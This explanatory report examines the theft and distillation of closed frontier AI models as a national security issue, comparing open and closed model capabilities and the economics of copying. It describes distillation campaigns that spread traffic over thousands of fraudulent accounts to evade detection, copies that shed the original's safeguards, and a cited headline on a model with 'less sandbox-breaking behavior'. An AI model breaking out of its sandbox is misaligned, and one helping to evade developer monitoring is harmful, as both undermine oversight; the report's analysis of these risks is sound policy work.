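# Closed frontier AI models and the national security risk of their extraction

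## What is a closed model, and what does it mean to extract one?

A closed AI model is one that its developer keeps on servers it controls and lets others use only through an app or a programming interface (API). Most frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached, are closed. Extraction means obtaining the capability of such a model without the developer's permission. This can be done by copying the model's files, acquiring the methods used to build it, or collecting its answers in bulk and training a new model on them. During 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and then the US government accused Chinese AI companies of collecting answers on a very large scale, and American officials began to describe the practice as a threat to national security.

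### Weights, training and running a model

A language model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to billions or trillions of dials, which an algorithm adjusts during training as it works through vast amounts of text, until the system can predict and then generate humanlike writing. The model's architecture determines which numbers act on which and in what order. The architecture produces nothing useful without the weights, but anyone who has the weights, the code for running them, and enough computers has a working model.

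Training a leading AI model costs far more than buying the hardware to run it. Toner (2026), the interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former member of OpenAI's board, testified to the US Senate in April 2026 that creating such a model takes a world-class team, months of research and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model takes only the file and the hardware to hold it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates the hardware needed for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. At one byte per weight, the model fills 405 gigabytes of memory and needs at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before the cost of servers. At two bytes per weight, the memory doubles and the chips cost about $300,000.

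Those are early 2025 prices for a model that is now old. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, so at one byte per weight its file would be 2.8 terabytes. Toner estimates that the leading closed models are a similar size, at several terabytes. A file that large can still be copied, and whoever copies it gets the model without paying to train it.

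A customer of a closed model gets no such file, and instead sends text to the developer and receives text back. The developer charges by the token, a fragment of a word. For Claude Fable 5.2, the most capable model Anthropic sells to the general public, Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* gives a standard price of $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received. That price does not include an account of how the model works. *Behold Mythos!*, a summary of the earlier Fable 5 on the education site DeepLearning.AI, lists the number of weights, the architecture, the training data and the training methods as undisclosed.

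The developer also controls how each request is handled. If a customer asks Fable 5.2 for code that exploits a security flaw, Anthropic's filters block the request and a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Still, answers carry information about the model that produced them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes an early case in which researchers with only API access worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using a testing tool from the open research group EleutherAI.

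### From internal use to fully open source

AI models range from fully closed to fully open. Solaiman divided this range into six levels, but five are enough to classify the models of late 2026.

The most closed models are used only by the developers that trained them. Outsiders cannot use these models and may not know they exist. DeepMind's Gopher, a language model that the company announced but did not release, was a well-known example a few years ago. Current examples are harder to name. Toner testified that frontier companies increasingly rely on their own models, some of them unreleased, to automate their work, but she did not name any.

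A developer can instead limit access to selected users. Anthropic does this with Claude Mythos 5.2, which organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply to use through verification programmes. Anthropic first offered the earlier Mythos 5, launched in June 2026, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 share one underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Approved users can therefore use Mythos for tasks that Fable's filters block, such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's consent to find security flaws), but they still cannot obtain a copy of the model. These filters are separate from the model, so Anthropic can tighten or loosen them without changing it, and a thief who copied only the weights would have the model without the filters.

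Fable 5.2 is an example of a model offered through a public API. Customers can reach it through Anthropic's platforms and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds. They can build products on it and send as many requests as they can pay for, within Anthropic's limits. They cannot inspect the model, alter it except in ways Anthropic offers, or keep using it after Anthropic cuts them off. Anthropic can also watch the traffic and slow down or ban an account.

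A developer that releases a model's weights gives up these controls. Moonshot released Kimi K3 for download on 27 July 2026, and anyone with the hardware can now run it in private and modify it. In GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, says the risk is that outsiders can "possess" the model, since a user can keep running an old version even after its developer finds a serious flaw in it. Solaiman and colleagues, however, distinguish between what a developer makes available and what people can practically run. Very few people own machines that could hold Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights, so most users of a model that size will rent it from a hosting company.

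A fully open-source model comes with more than its weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also requires the complete code for training and running the model, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Many models that people call open source don't meet these requirements. Olmicro, which the research institute Ai2 released on 30 November 2026, comes much closer. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five fully open models, released with their training code and snapshots of the weights from different points in training, so that outsiders can study how a model learns as well as what it does. The largest has 2.7 billion weights, about a thousandth as many as Kimi K3.

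A model can become more open than its developer chose to make it. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the company's servers before publishing the weights. Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days later.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that two members introduced in April, says a "closed-source" model must meet three conditions. The owner withholds the weights or other key technical information, terms of service govern use, and outsiders can access the model only through an interface the owner controls. The number of users doesn't matter, so Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are equally closed under this definition.

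### Three routes to a copy

Taking the weights is the most complete form of extraction. The thief then has the same model, can run it without limit and can build on it, which is why Toner ranks weights as the highest-priority property for these companies to protect.

Know-how is a looser category that covers code, architectures, the sequence of training steps, recipes for assembling training data, and much practical skill. Toner points out that such a secret may fit in a single sentence, and that researchers often carry these secrets between companies when they change jobs. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information of this sort. Anyone who obtains know-how still has to train a model with their own chips and data.

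In distillation, a developer sends many requests to a strong model (the teacher) and trains another model (the student) on the answers. This lets the developer speed up or skip some stages of building its own model, but Toner is firm that nobody can steal an entire model this way. How much of the teacher's ability the student gains depends on the method and the task.

| Route | What is taken | Is the copy exact? | Access needed | Would the owner notice? |
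|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the weights | The file of learned numbers | Yes | Entry to the servers that hold the file, by break-in or through an insider | Possibly: moving terabytes leaves signs, but the original stays in place |
| Taking know-how | Code, methods, data recipes | No; it helps in building a similar model | Internal documents or messages, or people who know the secret | Often not, if the secret is short or leaves in someone's memory |
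| Training on the answers | Answers in bulk | No; the student acquires part of the ability | An account, under a real or a false name | Often, since every request reaches the owner's servers, but many small accounts can hide the pattern |

The House bill uses "extraction" more narrowly. Its preamble mentions the acquisition of weights and architectures, but its working definition of a "model extraction attack" is based on querying the model. Breaking in and copying the weights would seem to fall outside that definition and under the older laws on trade secrets and computer crime.

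### When distillation is legitimate

Nobody in this dispute objects to distillation itself. Google researchers developed the modern form in 2015 for image and speech recognition, and the company now distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Gemini Flash series. Nvidia trained its Nemotron 3 Nano Omni partly on captions, questions and reasoning traces (written-out working) from other developers' models, including Alibaba's Qwen, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Moonshot's Kimi, and published a list of those models. The Decoder's *With Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, Nvidia reveals what really goes into a modern multimodal model* says the practice is common across the industry, but Nvidia's openness about it is unusual. In argmin's *Open and Shut*, the computer scientist Ben Recht notes that Ai2's open model Olmo, which he praises for documenting all its data, learned some of its reasoning from the outputs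 of the closed GPT-4.

What people dispute is permission, deception and scale, and they do not all weigh these alike.

The developer's terms of service set what is permitted. Toner describes outside researchers' distillation as largely accepted so long as they are not building a commercial competitor. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic judged that the Chinese companies were building one, and so had broken a contract. But a broken contract is a weak basis for a national security offence. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that supports legislation, complains that the House bill relies too heavily on terms of service and so defines extraction too broadly. The complaint is reasonable, because any one of three acts counts as extraction under the bill: getting around access controls, using false credentials, or violating terms that forbid training on the model's answers. A European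 university that bought answers openly, in its own name, and trained a small research model on them would meet that definition if the terms forbade it.

The case is stronger when deception is involved. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to run more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (an exchange is one request and its answer). Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it alleges that the three companies gained access through resellers who spread the traffic over many accounts. The accusations come from the injured party, and most of the evidence is private. When the Trump administration made a similar charge against Moonshot in July, the company denied it, and several AI researchers doubted that it was technically plausible.

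Scale is the hardest of the three to define. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. One such request is innocent, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, look like the manufacture of training data. In September 2026, three US security agencies took a similar position, accepting distillation as a legitimate and useful technique but objecting to "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. No number defines that phrase. Scale probably matters most as evidence of purpose, since nobody objects to a shop whose chatbot sends Claude a million customer questions.

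### The argument for treating extraction as a matter of state

The White House, the sponsors of the House bill and Anthropic all hold some version of the following argument.

1. A few companies hold the most capable models and keep them closed.
2. Those models are valuable, both commercially and to armies and intelligence services.
3. Others can copy them, wholly or in part, for much less than it cost to create them.
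4. Whoever has a copy can use it to do harm or to gain an advantage, without the safeguards that limited the original.
5. Protecting the models therefore concerns the state, and not only the companies that own them.

Most of the alarm is about the fourth step. Anthropic wrote that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that foreign laboratories could feed the capabilities into military and surveillance systems. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, went further in a memorandum of 23 April 2026. He accused foreign entities of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts (quoted in Asia Times) and wrote that distillation lets them "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models" (quoted by ASIS International).

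How much risk extraction adds depends on how good open models already are and on how the closed model is copied. If an open model such as Kimi K3 is nearly as good as the best closed ones, a copy of a closed model adds less to what anyone can already download. Most of the public accusations concern distillation, or training on a closed model's answers, which yields a partial copy, but the gravest consequences would follow most directly from theft of the weights, which yields an exact one. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular Chinese laboratory's work.

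The fifth step also depends on an unlisted premise, that the companies cannot or will not protect their models well enough alone. One version, from the Just Security article, is that Chinese laboratories gain a great deal from these campaigns and face almost no penalty, and that only a government can impose one large enough to change their behaviour. Another is that a company may spend less on security than the public would want, because losing a model causes it a commercial loss but it does not bear the harm that a copy might do to others. Neither version shows that a given measure is worth taking. Toner, who accepts that the distillation is real, warned the Senate that some ways of stopping it could make American companies less competitive and draw resources away from guarding against break-ins and insiders.

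## How concentrated is frontier capability, and how far behind are open models?

The case for treating extraction as a national security matter starts from the claim that a few companies hold the most capable models and keep them closed. In late 2026, those companies are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In November, the independent AI testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). All three models are closed, but the public can pay to use them.

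The strongest downloadable model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published on 5 November. It scores 47 on Artificial Analysis's index against 65 for Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta score in between.

Public rankings leave out some models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, which only approved users can access. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says leading companies do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The best public evidence of stronger unreleased models comes from mathematics, where OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in October, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Outsiders can't rank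 that model, so most published figures for the gap compare open models only with the closed models that companies have chosen to show.

### Three points in July, eighteen in November

Artificial Analysis runs each model through nine tests and combines the results into one score. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, it scored 57, against 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argued that a model this close to the frontier, at 40% less cost, would put pressure on American prices and on the case for ever-larger data centres. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost per task at $0.94 for Kimi K3, $2.75 for Fable 5 and $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 was therefore much cheaper than Anthropic's closed model, but only about 10% cheaper than OpenAI's, which is also closed and scored slightly higher than Kimi K3.

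*Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, explains that Artificial Analysis replaced many of its tests in October. The best open model trailed the leader by 3 points on the old tests and by 12 on the new ones, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Moonshot had not yet released K3.1 Pro's weights, and the best model that people could already download scored only 32.

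No model had become worse. For the first time, 60% of the score came from private questions or hidden answers. One new test, FrontierCode 2.0, sets 132 tasks from real open-source projects and measures whether the projects' maintainers would accept the model's changes, whereas older coding tests mostly check whether the code runs. By late November, Fable 5.2 had raised the top score to 65 and the gap to 18.

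The gap in points between two models depends heavily on the choice of questions. If the questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can tune its model to do well on them. Easy questions also hide differences between models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 94% and GPT-6 Astra 96%, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher. On HLE-Diamond, a much harder set, they score 39% and 66%. These scores come from *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, IT之家's report on the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

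Benchmark scores also depend on the effort setting. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3*, a commentary on the July model, notes that all its benchmark scores came from the maximum effort setting, typically with far more tokens than Fable or Sol used on similar tests. Fable 5's score from Artificial Analysis may understate the model's capability, because it was tested "with fallback", meaning that a weaker model's answers to blocked requests counted towards the score. The score therefore describes the product on sale rather than the underlying model alone.

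### How many months behind?

A lag in months is easier to interpret. It is the time since the closed frontier stood where the best open model stands now.

Epoch AI calculates this lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch resampled its data many times and refitted the index on each sample. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag was four months, or 8 index points. This threshold favors open models, and the lag rises to six months if the open model's best estimate has to be strictly higher. Epoch also warns that its figure may be too low, because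 open models tend to do worse on private tests.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model released in April (CAISI, 2026). It used a method from school examinations that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to all the results together, then rescales them so that a model with 400 more points of ability has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

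DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of succeeding at a given task, so where V4 Pro has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The American model closest to V4 Pro was GPT-5, which was then eight months old. According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched models that were two months old.

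| Open model | Lag on Artificial Analysis's index before October | Lag in CAISI's tests | Lag on hacking tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 2.2 months (yaroslavvb) | about 8 months | |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 3.4 months (yaroslavvb) | about 6 months | 4 to 7 months (AISI) |
| GLM-5.3 (tested October 2026) | | | 6 to 7 months (Barry) |

The left-hand figures come from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page by yaroslavvb that matches each open model to the earliest closed model with the same index score. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, uses a version of Epoch's index that covers only hacking. AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.

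CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the answer. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that the agency probably has a political agenda, and that Artificial Analysis's index showed a roughly constant gap while CAISI found a widening one. The suspicion is fair, but CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. Much of the disagreement comes from private tests. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, scored 75% on a public software test and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models*, an independent analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months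 on private ones.

Judged by private tests, which are the better guide to what a model can do on work it has not seen before, open models were probably six to eight months behind closed ones in mid-2026. Mowshowitz put Kimi K3 at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, but added that the months are "denser now". AI is improving faster, so a six-month lag in 2026 covers more progress than it did in 2024.

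### Results on hard tasks

An open model that is six months behind may still be unable to do a particular job at all. The clearest evidence on Kimi K3 comes from hacking tests that the British and American institutes ran together in July.

ExploitBench tests how powerful an attack a model can build from each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code inside the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is running the attacker's own code on the target. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

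In another test, The Last Ones, models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, so it was easier to attack than a real one.

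The gap between open and closed models nearly disappears on ordinary computer work. Moonshot's open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. IT之家 published these scores when Moonshot released the model's weights, and its figures include some of Moonshot's internal tests, so they may overstate the model's performance. But on the scientific version of Terminal-Bench, K3.1 Pro scored 38% and Astra 68%. Agent Arena, a ranking based on more than 17,500 working sessions with real users, placed K3.1 Pro first among open models and thirteenth overall.

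### How the gap has moved since 2023

Open models were far behind in 2023. Falcon-40B, an open model released in the United Arab Emirates in May of that year, scores 104 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 126 for OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release, and that no later model has led for much more than three months.

By yaroslavvb's measure, open models' lag peaked at almost ten months in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1 had only recently shown the value of this technique. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. *How far behind are open models* finds the smallest gap in its data around the time of R1's release.

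The closed developers then pulled ahead again. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index, about four points above Alibaba's open Qwen3-235B. By mid-December, GPT-5.2 had scored almost 154, seven points above DeepSeek's newest open model. But Artificial Analysis's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) shows the gap on its own index shrinking to 6 points in April 2026, from about 13 a year earlier, and Kimi K3 cut it to 3 in July. AISI also found that open models' lag on hacking tasks had shrunk to between four and seven months, from an earlier range of six to ten.

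The new tests account for part of the reversal since July, but six of the eighteen points appeared after the tests changed, when Anthropic released a better model. A new open model tends to look as good as the best closed models for a few weeks, until the next closed model is released.

### What keeps the frontier small

Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computation, which researchers count in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. These are Epoch's estimates of the computation used in the final training runs of five models, with their index scores.

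| Model | Developer | Released | Operations | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, US | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | xAI, US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba, China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot, China | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took about 33 times as much computation as training Qwen3-Max and 86 times as much as training Kimi K2.5. It labels its figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative, and it has none for newer American models such as GPT-5.5.

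Kimi K2.5, released half a year after Grok 4, scored slightly higher. A huge training run seems to give its developer a lead of several months, after which others reach the same level for much less.

The final training run is also only part of the cost of developing a model. Developers pay for experiments months before a release, and Epoch AI counts that research computing separately when it compares OpenAI with the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Spending has shifted towards post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a model that solves problems. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing rose from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026.

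Chips are the tightest limit on Chinese developers. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute," Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said, according to Fortune (2026). China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that cheap power cannot make up for missing chips. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT offers 2 petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) of low-precision computing, compared with 50 for Nvidia's Rubin R200, according to Tom's Hardware. Some restricted Nvidia chips have reached China anyway, as Axios notes, and Chinese companies have rented others in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The United States has since tightened the rules on such rentals, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases as a result.

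Some dispute that computing power determines a model's capability. Days before Kimi K3 appeared, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The Decoder quotes Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind, who argues that export controls and the investment boom both rest on the single assumption that computing power determines capability. Kimi K3 is good evidence against a strict version of that assumption, but it does not show that chips have stopped mattering, since it still fell short of the top models and its successor is further behind.

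Staff and data matter less, but they favour the same companies. Moonshot had roughly 300 employees when it released Kimi K3, and Qian reports that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of what American ones do. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Developers in both countries train on largely the same internet text, which is mostly Western. Specialised post-training data is harder to get, and China's industry for producing it is young.

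### Open models from outside China

The leading open models are Chinese partly because the strongest American companies have less reason to release the weights of their best models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that a smaller company can spread its influence by releasing weights even when it lacks the hardware to serve every user itself.

Western developers release open models, but none rivals the closed leaders. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026 as an American alternative to the Chinese models. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, though Ergo cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. In late October the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model,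 according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Large 4 is a little over a third the size of Kimi K3.

American and Chinese models are more closely matched among those small enough for people to run on their own machines. Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, scores 20 on Artificial Analysis's index, the same as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B. But Fortune reports that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, to generate some of the early training data for its original Inkling model.

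### How far the premise holds

Frontier capability is concentrated at any given moment. Three American companies hold the most capable public models, and their lead is large on the hardest scientific and hacking tasks.

The claim that frontier capability is concentrated in a few closed models is much weaker for any particular level of ability, because open models can catch up within months. In April 2026, AISI measured some of the largest jumps in hacking skill it has recorded, from two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By July, the open model Kimi K3 could sometimes complete a simulated network attack that only a handful of closed models had completed before. A perfect copy of a closed model would therefore give a rival that can download the best open model a head start of roughly six to eight months, or longer if the developer has not released the stolen model.

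Extraction may be one reason the lag is short, so a short lag doesn't prove that extraction is unimportant. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months if American companies block distillation, though several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation.

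## Why would a state, a rival company or a criminal want to copy a closed model?

The best closed models lead the best open ones by several months, so a copy is worth having for someone who can profit from those months, or who needs something that open models cannot yet do. Copying pays when

p × s × V − C > A

where p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, s is the share of the model's capability that the copier obtains, V is what the full capability is worth to the copier, C is the cost of copying, and A is the net gain from the best alternative, either building a model or using an open one.

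Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company values a closed model's full capability at $100 million. Breaking in to take the weights costs $2 million and has a 10% chance of success, so the expected gain is $8 million. Training on the model's answers costs $5 million and has a 90% chance of yielding 30% of the capability, worth $30 million, so the expected gain is $22 million. If the company could make $20 million by using an open model, it would do better to train on the answers. If a better open model raised that to $25 million, the company would do better to use the open model than to copy the closed one by either method.

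The formula makes value proportional to the share obtained, which is often wrong. A copy with most of the original's ability to break into a network may be worth nothing if it can't do the last step. A company already building its own model also doesn't have to choose between copying and building, because it can add the copied answers to its training data. It only has to decide whether the answers are worth more than they cost.

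Keeping a model closed lowers a thief's chance of getting the weights (p) and raises the cost of trying (C), because the thief has to break into the developer's servers. But it also makes the thief's alternative worse (A), because nobody can download the best capability for free, and makes a copy more valuable (V), because few others would have the same capability. A customer who can rent Claude gains little from owning it, apart from privacy, freedom from the filters and protection against losing the account. A copy is worth more to a Chinese company, because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. A determined copier can also use the API to reproduce part of the capability cheaply.

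C also includes penalties. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) puts these near zero for the Chinese laboratories. When Anthropic bans their accounts, other accounts replace them within hours.

### What 28.8 million answers would cost

In June 2026 Anthropic accused operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba of running 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the operators were harvesting the answers of Opus models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a price of $25 per million tokens for answers from Claude Opus 5, which came out after the campaign. At that price, and assuming 2,000 tokens per answer, the answers would total 57.6 billion tokens and cost $1.44 million.

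Prices vary by model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $40 for that model, which would make the bill $2.3 million. Discounts could lower the bill, since Anthropic's rate card halves the price of Mythos 5.1 for batch jobs.

Developing a frontier model costs hundreds or thousands of times as much. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of the models it released. Epoch AI, relying on reporting by The Information, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on training at $4.1 billion.

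| Spending on computing | Amount | Multiple of $1.44 million |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, research and development, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 98 |
| Z.ai, research and development, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 150 |
| OpenAI, final training runs, 2024 | about $500 million | about 350 |
| Anthropic, training, 2025 | $4.1 billion | about 2,800 |
| OpenAI, research and development, 2024 | about $5 billion | about 3,500 |

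Spending has grown a great deal since. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. Those totals include the cost of serving customers.

The comparison exaggerates the saving, because $1.44 million buys only training data, while the billions paid for finished models. The $1.44 million also excludes the cost of the text the copier sends. A request about software can include tens of thousands of tokens of existing code. At 50,000 tokens per request and Opus 5's input price of $5 per million tokens, the requests would add $7.2 million. The copier must also pay resellers' fees, staff to write the prompts and sort the answers, and for computers to train the student. The student also needs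 training on ordinary text before another model's answers are much use to it. A copier therefore still has to pay for some of the hardware and research staff that developing a frontier model requires. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI found that hardware made up 47–67% of that development cost and research staff 29–49%.

At the same length and price, the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax would cost $650,000, only about half a percent of what MiniMax spent on research computing in a year.

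The larger saving may be in experiments. Denain and Wu point out that a frontier company pays for many experiments to learn which ideas work, whereas a follower can learn from the results and skip many of them. A follower should therefore use a larger share of its research computing for final training runs. The share is 9.6% at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and only 12.3% at Z.ai, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to establish whether followers generally use a larger share.

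### Who would want a copy?

The public evidence is strongest for rival companies, though much of it is accusations by their competitors. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If that is right, MiniMax wanted the newest capability and was watching for it.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that copying gives rivals the benefit of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. He called the gains "substantial", though Anthropic could not precisely quantify them (Fox News, *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*). Ryan Fedasiuk thinks Washington overrates them. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026), he argues that DeepSeek's R1 owed its efficiency mainly to a change in the company's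 own reinforcement learning, and that ending copying campaigns would "slow, not stop, Chinese progress".

American companies have the same motive to save time and money. Elon Musk told a federal court that distillation is "standard practice" (Thorbecke, 2026, *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*).

A state might want a copy for its armed forces and intelligence services, or to get around a shortage of chips. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that found the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China has 14%. A government with a smaller share gains more from any capability its companies can get without training a model from scratch.

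The evidence that a state is behind the copying is weaker. Three US security agencies said in September that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns run by six Chinese companies, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). That does not show that the government directed them. The agencies also treat distillation as part of China's industrial policy, but CyberScoop reports that they infer this from the scale of the campaigns. China rejects the accusations, and its embassy in Washington said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", TechRadar reports.

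Intelligence agencies have a further reason to want their own copy of a model, which is that the developer couldn't monitor how they used it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking group that used Claude to break into Ukrainian and European government accounts, and that spent several days reverse-engineering a drone's vision system from stolen files. Anthropic considers the group's methods consistent with Russian state espionage. It was able to detect and disrupt the group because the group used Claude through a service Anthropic could monitor. It is an inference that Russia would try to steal a model to avoid this monitoring.

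There is good evidence that criminals have stolen access to AI models. Anthropic says suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless paid, took AI API keys during several break-ins. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A key is much easier to steal than a model, and for most crimes it is just as useful until its owner notices the theft.

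Some people also sell access to closed models or the models' answers. Middlemen in China resell access to Claude through "transfer stations". The researcher Zilan Qian, quoted by Thorbecke, thinks the idea that all these accounts serve distillation is probably overblown, since students and professors use them too. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), foreign developers have bought logs of conversations that other people held with American models through legitimate accounts.

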